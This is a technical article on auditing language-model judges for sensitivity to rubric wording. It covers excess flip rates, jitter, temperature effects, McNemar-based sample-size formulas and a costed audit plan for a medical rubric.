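Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the models under test but never the judge's, so their result doesn't settle the matter for judges. Their averages can also hide changes on single questions. When people checked the answers to 300 questions, 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 wordings or incorrectly under all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the wording, although average accuracy hardly moved.

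### Measuring wording against the judge's own noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested language-model judges on 880 items from datasets with human labels. The items cover four tasks: rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, deciding whether a statement is true, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each task has five short instructions, and the judge evaluates each item under two of them. For example, one pair for the factual task is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a required answer of YES or NO.

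The judge evaluates each item twice with each of the two prompts, which gives four verdicts per item. The excess flip rate is the flip rate between the prompts minus the average jitter of the two prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues express the same quantity as a loss of agreement, so a loss of 0.05 is an excess flip rate of 5%. They ran 25 judges, all but one at temperature zero.

This is the second version of the benchmark. The researchers withdrew the first after reviewers found serious faults. The items were written into the program's code, although the paper described them as coming from public benchmarks. In every comparison of two answers, the correct one came first, so a judge that always chose A got a perfect score. One factual instruction asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was correct. When a response was correct, a judge that answered NO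 to the first question and YES to the second was right both times, but the program counted a flip.

In that last fault, the rewrite changed the question. It showed up because the flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to the instruction as the cause. The first version also relied on three judges from one company, and the researchers have retracted its claim that the task matters more than the choice of judge. In the new version, every instruction for a task requires the same answers in the same direction, and each pair of candidates appears in both orders.

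### Why both prompts need a second run

Suppose that a judge picks A with probability 0.9 under the original prompt and 0.7 under a rewrite. If the calls are independent, two verdicts agree when both are A or both are B:

| Comparison | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Original, run twice | 0.9² + 0.1² | 0.82 |
| Rewrite, run twice | 0.7² + 0.3² | 0.58 |

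The judge's agreement with itself is 0.82 on the original prompt and 0.58 on the rewrite, an average of 0.70. Its agreement between the two wordings is 0.66, so the change due to rewording is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04. An auditor who repeated only the original prompt would get 0.66 − 0.82 = −0.16, four times as large, and one who repeated only the rewrite would get 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08, which would wrongly suggest that the judge agrees with itself more when the wording changes.

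The average works for any number of possible verdicts. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two prompts, then

Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

The right-hand side is zero when the two prompts produce the same probabilities and negative otherwise. Repeating only one prompt adds an error equal to half the difference between the two self-agreement rates. In the example, that error is (0.82 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.12, which is the gap between −0.04 and −0.16.

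The error can be large. When Zhao and colleagues added a note praising one program's tone, a small judge's jitter fell from 41% to 14%. An auditor who reran only the prompt without the note would underestimate the excess flip rate by almost 14 points. Weng and colleagues repeated their original policy but ran each rewrite once, and Kim and colleagues reran only the original rubric, so both papers' excess flip rates could be too high or too low. This may explain some of Weng and colleagues' negative rates, although chance could also produce them.

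The earlier example with 100 pairs of answers about medicines has the same weakness. It subtracted 3% jitter, measured on the original prompt, from an 8% flip rate to get an excess flip rate of 5%. If jitter under the rewrite were 7%, the two jitter rates would average 5%, and the excess flip rate would be 3%.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found a related error in studies that run many prompts a few times each. With so few calls, even identical prompts produce different mixes of verdicts by chance, and the difference looks like an effect of wording. To show this, they labelled copies of one prompt as different prompts, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per copy, the usual estimate of the effect was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005.

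The correction compares each call only with other calls, whereas the usual method in effect also counts each call as agreeing with itself. If two calls under one prompt return A and B, the usual method treats the prompt as half A and half B and calculates a self-agreement of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, although the observed agreement is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues collect two separate calls per prompt, which is enough to remove this bias on average.

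Without the correction, an auditor may choose the wrong judge. On one set of items, the usual estimate of sensitivity to wording was 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. The correction reversed their order, lowering the estimates to 0.005 for Qwen and 0.018 for Gemma.

### What rewording cost

On all four tasks, the judges in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study agreed with themselves less across wordings than on reruns.

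| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Average loss of agreement | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Better response | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The averages exclude any result for which the judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of reruns. Including those results lowers the loss on coherence to 0.158 and changes the other losses by at most 0.005.

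The researchers treat a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Alibaba models. Related models may share sensitivities, so counting each one as independent evidence makes the averages look 1.4 to 1.6 times more precise than they are. The researchers therefore group the judges by vendor when they test whether each task's average loss exceeds the threshold. All four averages exceed it if every judge counts separately, but only those for coherence and factual accuracy do after grouping.

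The averages for all four tasks are also distinguishable from zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. By the formula above, any difference between the probabilities under two prompts produces a loss, so with enough data, almost any rewording would give an average distinguishable from zero.

Randomness and rigid answer matching cannot explain the largest losses. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence rating every time it received the same prompt, and all its ratings were readable, but its rating changed on a third of the summaries when the instruction changed. At most 0.8% of any judge's coherence ratings were unreadable.

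In another case, answer matching does seem to be responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent loss of 0.158 when choosing relevant passages about COVID-19, and it refused a quarter of the requests. Of the replies it did give, 33% were unreadable under one prompt and 12% under the other. On the 187 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both prompts, the loss disappeared. Hua and colleagues describe the same artifact, but here it occurs in the judge's output. An auditor can detect it by reporting refusals and unreadable replies separately for each wording.

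Much of the loss on coherence comes from the number of possible scores. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, because most of the changes had been moves of one point. Coherence still had the largest loss, but it was about 1.3 times the loss on factual accuracy, down from three times. A different dividing line might have reduced the loss by more or less.

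The larger loss matters if a developer trains a model on the full ratings, and the smaller if the developer only uses the ratings to filter out summaries rated below 4.

The losses of 3% to 6% on the three two-verdict tasks are similar in size to Weng and colleagues' results for safety policies, where the excess ranged from about −1% to 8% depending on the judge. The two studies used different judges and very different prompts, so the similarity is some evidence that ordinary rewording changes a few percent of such verdicts.

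Judges differ a good deal. On coherence, the loss ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models, and many single-judge results are too imprecise to support a ranking.

### How a noisy judge can look insensitive

Because the formula squares the difference, random variation can shrink the loss sharply even when the judge still favours opposite verdicts under the two wordings. Suppose a judge returns "safe" 95% of the time under one wording and 5% under another. The loss is ½(0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.81. If random variation moves these rates to 60% and 40%, the loss falls to ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04.

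Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, which sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let them control the temperature.

| Task and method | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on reruns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, direct calls | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Coherence, harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |
| Factual accuracy, direct calls | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.044 |
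| Factual accuracy, harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.010 |

The loss shrank by 40% to 86% across the four tasks, but the judge did not become more dependable. Rewording the coherence instruction changed 44% of the ratings, up from 21%. The excess flip rate fell because reruns of the same prompt became even less consistent. The batches also gave the model 50 items at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate random variation. Still, it shows that an auditor should test a judge in the same software that will run it.

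Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of randomness by changing only the temperature. They tested Qwen3.6-27B on 40 items with 48 wordings and both answer orders:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | 35% | 0.6% |
| Agreement across wordings | 57% | 71% |
| Wording effect, usual estimate | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Wording effect, corrected estimate | 0.011 | 0.054 |

With 48 wordings, the corrected estimate is almost the same as the excess flip rate between two randomly chosen wordings. It rose nearly fivefold as the temperature fell. The usual estimate did not change, because the drop in random variation happened to cancel the rise in the wording effect. A developer who looked only at agreement across wordings would have concluded that the lower temperature made the judge less sensitive to wording. The corrected estimate also rose in tests with new items and new wordings,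 and it rose by a smaller amount in a second model, Gemma 4 31B.

Lowering the temperature can increase the effect of wording without giving the judge new biases. In a simple model that Feng and colleagues describe, a judge leans slightly towards A under one prompt and slightly towards B under the other. Random variation hides both leanings at a high temperature, but at temperature zero each one determines the verdict. Whether the noisier judge is "less sensitive" is partly a matter of definition, since wording does explain fewer of its flips. But a developer who measures the effect at one temperature can't assume that it will be the same at another.

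The net shift is less affected by this problem because it doesn't square the difference. When the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the excess flip rate is only 4%, but the net shift is 20 percentage points. If this happened on every item in a training set, a fifth of the labels would move from A to B on balance. An auditor who ignored excess flip rates below 5%, as Weng and colleagues' practical threshold suggests, would miss it. Bellibatlu and colleagues' measure can't reveal such a shift either, because it ignores direction.

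### How much noise to expect

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate. It is lower than jitter, which is how often two runs disagree with each other. If 14% of the verdicts on every pair were in the minority, two runs would disagree about 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. The average jitter here is lower than that because the variation is concentrated in some pairs, but the figures for individual pairs imply at least 18% for both judges. Some of that jitter may come from the display order of the answers, which also changed at random between runs.

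Those runs used temperature 1. At temperature 0, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so auditors still need to measure jitter at low temperatures.

Yagubyan also compared two prompts on ten of the pairs, with 20 runs per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes could be chance, because even a majority of 20 runs is unreliable on a close pair. Yagubyan estimates that such a majority matches the verdict from all 50 runs about 97% of the time, so we would expect one or two changes even if wording had no effect.

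The two prompts also differ in more than style. One lists helpfulness, correctness and completeness as criteria, while the other asks which answer better satisfies the request and tells the judge to "think step by step". Yagubyan calls them semantically equivalent, but someone could reasonably weigh the answers differently under each. For an auditor, the most useful result may be the change in the minority share itself, which rose or fell by an average of 13.4 points between the prompts. This is direct evidence that jitter under one prompt is a poor guide to jitter under another.

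Close items account for much of the variation. Yagubyan found an average minority share of 23.6% on the 15 pairs classed as hard and 2.9% on the other 14. The split is somewhat circular, since the minority share also determined which pairs counted as hard. Wording can still have a real effect on near ties. If a phrase tips most close calls towards the more cautious answer, it biases the training labels even though each verdict is defensible. Weng and colleagues also found excess flips on records where human labels agreed, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

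Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, studied noise without changing the wording. They sent 100 identical requests to a commercial service on two consecutive days, each asking a judge to rank ten candidates. They registered their pass marks in advance, requiring 99 of the rankings to be the same, but only 78 were. All the requests succeeded, and nothing in the information the service returned indicated a change.

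Their follow-up tests suggest that the passage of time didn't cause the differences between runs. Typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Across four providers, typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%. One likely cause is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang ran a judge on their own server, using software meant to prevent this. Identical requests gave different rankings 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. They caution that this doesn't prove commercial services vary for the same reason.

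A judge's jitter can vary with the conditions it runs under. If the original prompt runs on a quiet server and the reworded prompt on a busy one, an auditor could mistake the effect of those conditions for an effect of wording. Alternating the two prompts avoids this by running both under the same conditions.

The size of the noise also depends on what counts as a change. In the two runs where 22% of the rankings differed, the top candidate differed in only 5%, and only 1.4% of the pairs of candidates switched places. A developer who needs only the best candidate could reasonably ignore most of the changes, but should choose the measure before seeing the results. Near ties can also make rankings unstable when the scores are stable. In an earlier experiment in the same study, the judge's scores typically moved by 0.007 on a rerun, but the smallest gap between two candidates was typically less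 than a billionth. In 84% of the tasks, all the candidates were correct or all were wrong, so the judge had little to rank.

### Whether the two prompts ask the same question

The remaining explanation is that rewording the instructions changed their meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark uses 40 pairs of instructions, ten for each task, and no independent person checked that both instructions in a pair call for the same judgement. A program checked that they allow the same answers, do not reverse the question and use the vocabulary of the task. The researchers also had language models compare the instructions in each pair, and the models unanimously found that they matched. But the researchers discarded this result as circular because the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs and its tests for equivalence instead of judging the instructions as shown. Feng and colleagues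 also leave human checks of their wordings to future work.

One coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". Another begins "Score this text's coherence" and gives the same two ends of the scale. These seem to call for the same rating. Some of the other pairs are more debatable. "Fact-check the statement below" may invite closer scrutiny than asking whether the statement is accurate, and a "stronger" response is not always a "better" one. A change of meaning therefore more plausibly explains the modest losses on those tasks than the large loss on coherence.

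Pecher and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to coherence. The instructions name the task and the permitted scores but describe only 1 and 5. They don't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, so small changes in wording may affect which score the judge gives. A full rubric that describes every score might reduce the loss, or its greater length might add more wording that can affect the scores. To test this, one could write such a rubric, have people certify several rewrites of it, and run them on the same 250 summaries with every prompt repeated.

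Testing whether two instructions differ in meaning requires people to grade the items as well as compare the instructions. Two randomly chosen groups could rate the same summaries, each group using one instruction from the pair. The researchers would compare agreement between people in different groups with the average agreement within each group, using the same formula as for the judge. Nobody would rate a summary twice, so remembering an earlier rating could not create false agreement.

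People often disagree about coherence, and that disagreement would shrink their measured loss just as randomness shrinks a judge's. The researchers should therefore also compare the two groups' average ratings. If the averages matched but the judge's verdicts changed, the change would be the judge's error. If people's ratings moved in the same direction as the judge's, the instructions probably differ in meaning, and at least part of the judge's loss would be a correct response to that difference.

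## How many items, rewrites and repeats an audit needs

No published standard sets how many items, rewrites or repeats a rubric audit needs. Researchers have used or recommended anything from ten items to several hundred. Standard formulas can narrow that range, but their results depend on how often verdicts flip. Flip rates, correlations and prices given below without a named source are assumptions, and an auditor should replace them with figures from a small pilot.

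### The formula for a paired test

An audit runs two prompts on the same items, and only the items whose verdict flips can show which way a rewrite pushes the judge. If the rewrite favours neither verdict, the flips should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would usually make it. The number of items it needs is

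n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − s²))² / s²

where d is the flip rate and s is the net shift, both written as fractions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of size s. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two diagnostic tools, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. Other versions exist, and according to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* they give slightly different numbers.

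For a flip rate of 10% and a net shift of 5 points, the two terms in the bracket are 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.620 and 0.84 × 0.312 = 0.262. The square of their sum is 0.778. Dividing that by 0.0025 and rounding up gives 312 items.

| Flip rate | Net shift | Flips in each direction | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 7.5% and 2.5% | 312 |
| 30% | 9.5 points | 19.75% and 10.25% | 259 |
| 40% | 27.9 points | 33.95% and 6.05% | 38 |

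The shifts of 9.5 and 27.9 points match effects from an experiment with deliberately altered rubrics, which the next section covers. If the items have correct labels, the same formula also works with s as the net loss of correct verdicts.

When s is small, the formula is close to n = 7.84d / s². Doubling the flip rate therefore doubles the number of items needed, and halving the shift quadruples that number.

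In the earlier example with 100 pairs of answers about medicines, six verdicts flipped one way and two the other. A split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time if the rewrite favoured neither answer, so the 4-point shift could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true shift of that size at the same flip rate would take 390 pairs.

An auditor who already has a fixed set of items can turn the formula around to get the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true shift that the test would find with 80% power:

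minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8√(d / n)

For 100 pairs and a flip rate of 8%, this is 7.9 points, so nearly every flip would have to go the same way. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which derives this version, warns against treating it as a threshold for significance, because a test sometimes detects smaller effects but misses them more often. It also shows why the flip rate matters as much as the number of items. A gain of 3.0 points from one technique was more informative than a gain of 3.5 from another, because the first changed fewer answers overall.

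The formula is least accurate when there are few flips. The case with 38 items would produce about 15 flips, and *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* cites advice to calculate exact probabilities when there are fewer than about 20. However, the usual exact test is conservative. With eight flips, a split of seven to one is just short of significant (p = 0.07). The mid-p version, which gives the observed split half weight, makes the same split significant (p = 0.04). In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the mid-p test needed at most three more pairs than the standard approximation, while the usual exact test had clearly less power. Auditors should plan on a few more than 38 items whichever exact test they use.

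Small audits also exaggerate the effects they find. If eight of 100 verdicts flip and the auditor uses the usual exact test, the result is significant only if all eight flip in the same direction. The true shift might be 4 points, but any significant result would give an estimate of 8 points.

An audit needs far fewer items if it tests both prompts on the same ones. To detect a rise in the approval rate from 50% to 55%, an auditor would need about 312 shared items, or 1,560 per prompt if each prompt had different items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller reduction when comparing 40 pairs of language models, where an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. The reduction is larger in a rubric audit because one judge's verdicts under two similar prompts match more often than the results of two different models.

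### Jitter and the value of repeats

Because jitter adds to the flip rate but not, on average, to the net shift, a noisy judge is more expensive to audit. For a rewrite with a net shift of 5 points and an excess flip rate of 5%, the formula gives:

| Average jitter | Flip rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 155 |
| 5% | 10% | 312 |
| 10% | 15% | 469 |
| 20% | 25% | 782 |

With the jitter that Weng and colleagues measured, an audit would need about 370 items to detect the same shift in GPT-5.4-mini and about 180 to detect it in Claude Haiku 4.5.

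An auditor can reduce the noise by running each prompt several times on every item and averaging the verdicts. With K runs per prompt, the d in the formula for the minimum detectable effect becomes roughly

excess flip rate + jitter / K

Repeats shrink only the second part, while new items shrink the effect of both. The next table shows four ways to divide 1,200 calls, assuming a 5% excess flip rate and 5% jitter.

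| Items | Runs per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 300 | 2 | 4.4 points |
| 120 | 5 | 6.3 points |
| 60 | 10 | 8.5 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, includes an example that follows the same pattern. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions with one answer each would take the same number of calls and lower the minimum detectable effect to about 4.2 points.

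Repeats are still worth running if suitable items are scarce. They are also the only way to measure jitter, and two runs of each prompt are enough for that. When Weng and colleagues increased the reruns of their original policy from three to six, their jitter estimates changed by at most 0.4 points and the pooled excess flip rates by at most 0.8.

Yagubyan recommends many more runs, 11 in general and at least 15 on items where the judge is especially inconsistent. The extra runs are meant to make the majority verdict on each item dependable. In a test of 100 items, they would reduce the number of verdicts that differ from the long-run majority from about 14 to about 5. That is useful for producing training labels, but it is an inefficient way to measure a net shift.

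Repeats are useful only if they are new runs. During the experiments for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that passed requests to the judges returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges appeared not to vary between runs. Comparing the identifiers attached to the replies exposed the problem.

The n in the formula is the number of items, not the number of calls an auditor makes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show each pair of candidates in both orders, so their relevance task has 500 rows but only 250 independent items. Like Weng and colleagues, they calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole items, which keeps all the verdicts on an item together. Resampling single verdicts would make the results look more precise than they are.

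### When a shift affects only some of the items

A rewrite may change verdicts on one subject and nowhere else. Suppose that it causes a net shift of 9.5 points on questions about children's medicines, and that these are 5% of the items. Over the whole set, the shift is 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.475 points. At an overall flip rate of 10%, detecting that would take about 34,800 items. (The rounded constants in the formula give 34,750.)

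The number is so large because dilution affects it twice over. If a share f of the items has a shift s and the rest have none, the overall shift is fs, and the approximate formula becomes

n = 7.84d / (fs)²

Testing only the affected items removes f from the formula. At the same flip rate, this cuts the number of items needed by a factor of 1 / f², which is 400 when f is 5%. Even if the flip rate on children's medicines were 30%, the auditor would need only 259 items about them. A random sample would need about 5,200 items to contain that many, but the auditor can sort the items by subject first and send only the relevant ones to the judge.

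But an auditor seldom knows which subject to test. Testing 20 subjects at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰) if the tests are independent and the rewrite has no effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each test must be significant at the 0.25% level, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02. The number of items needed per subject rises from 259 to 493, or 9,860 for all 20 subjects. That total is large, but it is less than a third of the 34,800 items that the diluted test needs, and a positive result identifies the subject.

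Holm's method is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni's and carries the same overall risk of a false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues use it for their four main comparisons, one per task. For the results of single judges they use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the positive results below a chosen level, here 10%. With this method, 68 of 87 results were significant, so about seven could be false alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for subjects to investigate further. Holm's is the better choice for an auditor who plans to reject a rubric because of a single positive result.

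These corrections work only if the auditor lists the subjects in advance. Someone who looks at the results first and then tests the subject with the most flips has in effect tested all of them.

Weng and colleagues report results separately for every type of risk with at least 15 items. Pooling three equivalent rewrites helps a little, but 15 items are still very few. For a single rewrite, the usual exact test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance. The rewrite would have to change about half of the verdicts to produce that many reliably. The breakdown can suggest where to look, but a low figure for one type of risk is not evidence that the judge is stable there.

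### Clauses that rarely apply

Some clauses of a rubric affect so few items that a random sample may contain none of them. If a clause applies to a share f of items, the chance that n random items all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives roughly

n = 3 / f

| Share of items the clause affects | Items for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

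One affected item is too few to measure a clause's effect. If a clause affects 1% of items, an auditor would need about 1,570 items for a 95% chance of including at least ten that it affects. It's usually better to write items that trigger the clause. For the exception about prescribed drugs, these would be questions in which the user mentions a doctor's prescription. The auditor then has to multiply the shift on these items by f, the share of ordinary items that trigger the clause, to estimate the effect on ordinary material.

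If no verdict flips on 100 random items, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3%.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget covers how many rewrites an audit runs and how far each one may depart from the original.

Several rewrites of one rubric, tested on the same items, give partly redundant results. If the results for one item under different rewrites have a correlation of r, the formula for judges with correlated errors applies again, and averaging over R rewrites multiplies the variance by

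[1 + (R − 1)r] / R

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable starting assumption. Jitter alone would produce it, because the auditor compares every rewrite with the same run of the original, so any noise in that run affects all the comparisons. At that correlation, using three rewrites multiplies the variance by (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, which cuts it by one third. Adding more rewrites could never cut it by more than half, while tripling the number of items would cut it by two thirds.

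This comparison slightly favors extra items over extra rewrites, because it leaves out the extra runs of the original that extra items need. Running 100 items with the original and three rewrites takes 400 calls. The same 400 calls would cover 200 items with the original and one rewrite, which halves the variance. Adding items is therefore still the better use of calls, but by a smaller margin.

Adding items makes the estimate for one kind of rewrite more precise but reveals little about other kinds. In Weng and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2's excess flip rate was only 1.2% for changes in sentence structure and 0.6% for changes in vocabulary, but 9.1% for moved exceptions. An auditor who tried only the first two kinds would have missed the effect of moving exceptions, however many items they used.

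This is the same limit that *Ask Which, Not How Good* found for single judges. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark, one judge would need 153 items to match the reliability of two judges on 30. On the other three sets of items, with the full panel of nine judges, no number of items would be enough. The algebra carries over to rewrites. If the true net shift varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points (an assumption), the average over R wordings has a minimum detectable effect of at least 2.8 × 3 / √R, even with unlimited items:

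| Rewrites | Smallest possible minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points |
| 3 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

With only a few rewrites these figures are optimistic, since the auditor must also estimate the standard deviation from the same few wordings.

Finding the worst ordinary wording takes more rewrites. By the same reasoning as for rare clauses, 29 randomly chosen rewrites give a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth.

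An auditor can test more rewrites without making more calls by using different rewrites for different items, as in the studies by Weng and colleagues and by Bellibatlu and colleagues. However, this makes individual wordings hard to compare. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, if two pairs of instructions produce different results, the reason could be the instructions or the items. To identify a bad wording, an auditor has to run every wording on the same items.

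Checking the rewrites can also take more work than running them. In Weng and colleagues' first round, certifying 500 rewrites took 9,000 ratings. Ten rewrites shared among all the items would need 180. Longer policies also take more work to check, which Weng and colleagues name as an obstacle to auditing rubrics with hundreds of clauses.

There is no accepted unit for measuring how far a rewrite departs from the original. Weng and colleagues' program limits the change in length and requires rewrites to keep the words for the verdicts. Rewrites that pass a structural check can still differ in reading difficulty, by up to 3.7 school grades in Bellibatlu and colleagues' pairs. They can also differ in order. In one relevance pair, the query comes almost halfway through one instruction and near the beginning of the other. An auditor could reasonably set two limits, changing one clause at a time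 to locate an effect and rewriting the whole rubric to see how much ordinary rewording can matter. Larger changes produce more flips, but more of those flips may be correct responses to a change in meaning.

### How current practice compares

Weng and colleagues planned for 300 items, which they calculate gives more than 85% power to detect an excess flip rate of 5%. They used 200 items from a second benchmark, for 80% power to detect a rate of 7%. The 500 items take 4,000 calls, at eight calls per item.

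A separate formula in the same paper gives lower numbers, 185 items for an excess of 5% and 477 for 3%, assuming jitter of 5%. It treats jitter as known, although the audit has to estimate it. DeepSeek had exactly 5% jitter, so its results are a fair test of the formula. Multiplying the half-width of a 95% confidence interval by 2.8 / 1.96 gives the minimum detectable effect. With 200 items, DeepSeek's intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 4.6 points for sentence structure, 5.6 for vocabulary and 8.1 for moved exceptions. So 185 items would have been enough to detect a 5% excess only for changes to sentence structure.

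Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate a minimum detectable effect for every combination of judge and task. In 36 of the 87 combinations that met their standard for repeatability, the estimated effect was smaller than this minimum, and they call those results uninformative. That is too harsh for the ones that were statistically significant. There were at least 17 of these, because 68 of the 87 results were significant and only 51 reached their minimum. For example, the Qwen 3.6 Flash judge lost 3.8 points of agreement on factual accuracy, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.8. Its minimum detectable effect, calculated as for DeepSeek, was about 4.0 points. The study detected this effect, though it would often have missed one of that size. The results below the minimum that were not significant can't show that those judges are stable.

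Their data also give a rough guide to how many items an audit needs. With 250 items and four calls per item, the minimum detectable loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 3.7 points on the yes-or-no factual task and 7.4 on the 1-to-5 coherence ratings. Halving either figure would take 1,000 items.

The advice in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* is harder to defend. It recommends re-scoring a fixed audit set after any change to the model, with 30 to 50 items for yes-or-no labels, 50 to 100 for finer scales and 100 as the default. It states 30 to 50 items can detect a change of 0.05 in kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. If the items are split evenly between the two labels, that change equals 2.5 points of accuracy, or one verdict in a set of 40 items. The paired formula gives a requirement of 312 items to detect such a change if every flip goes the same way,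 and about 1,250 if the flip rate is 10%.

The same guide treats a change of 0.05 as a reason to investigate. On 100 balanced items with 5% jitter, a single rerun of an unchanged judge would exceed that limit about a quarter of the time. Taking a majority over many runs, as the guide does, would make this less common. For simple labels, the guide recommends three to five paraphrases with at least 10 runs of each, preferably 20, on one or two model families. This requires at least 30 calls per item, which makes sense for producing stable labels but leaves little money for more items.

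A hundred items may be enough for a cruder question, such as whether a judge can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests this, recommends at least 100. Judges that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, although the underlying statistic kept changing as the number of items grew. It takes fewer items to establish whether a judge far from the borderline passes or fails than to estimate a small shift.

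*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) is closer to what small effects require. It searched for hidden biases by comparing inputs that differed in one concept, and used McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. The final stage of testing used between 766 and 2,500 pairs, and the smallest biases it detected were between 1.5 and 2.2 points. The tests ran in stages, with a stricter standard at the early ones, so that strong effects could end a test before it used every pair. A rubric audit could save calls in the same way. (Continuous monitoring needs the betting method described earlier.)

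### A costed plan

The following plan is for a developer checking a 12-clause medical rubric before using it to produce training labels. It assumes two possible verdicts, an excess flip rate of 5% and an average jitter of 5%.

| Step | Items | Calls per item | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Overall test | 320 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Tests of four chosen subjects | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |
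| Items written for each clause | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| Deliberately lenient rubric | 50 of the 320 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 1,290 | | 3,370 |

The pilot runs the original rubric and one rewrite twice each. It gives a first estimate of jitter and the flip rate, and shows whether the service returns stored replies or the judge produces unreadable ones. If the flip rate is well above 10%, the developer should make the later steps larger before starting them.

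The overall test uses ten certified rewrites, each on 32 of the items, and runs both prompts twice. Sampling gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the net shift has a standard deviation of 3 points across wordings, using only ten wordings adds a standard error of 0.95 points. The combined standard error is then 1.8 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 5 points.

The audit uses 200 items for each of the four subjects, such as children's medicines, and runs each prompt once. If the flip rate in a subject is 15%, a test with Holm's correction for four subjects needs at most 183 items to detect a shift of 9.5 points. The other 17 items allow for differences between the rewrites.

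With ten items per clause, an audit can detect only a very large effect, so a person should read every verdict that flips. The lenient rubric tests whether a judge ignores its instructions. Fifty items are plenty for that, since even the least responsive of Weng and colleagues' judges changed about a third of its verdicts.

At an assumed 2 cents per call, the judge costs about $67, far less than the human work. Three annotators spending 20 minutes each on each of the ten rewrites would take 10 hours in total, and writing the 120 items for the clauses at five minutes each would take another 10. At $40 an hour, those 20 hours cost $800. Collecting the other items and reading the flips would add to this.

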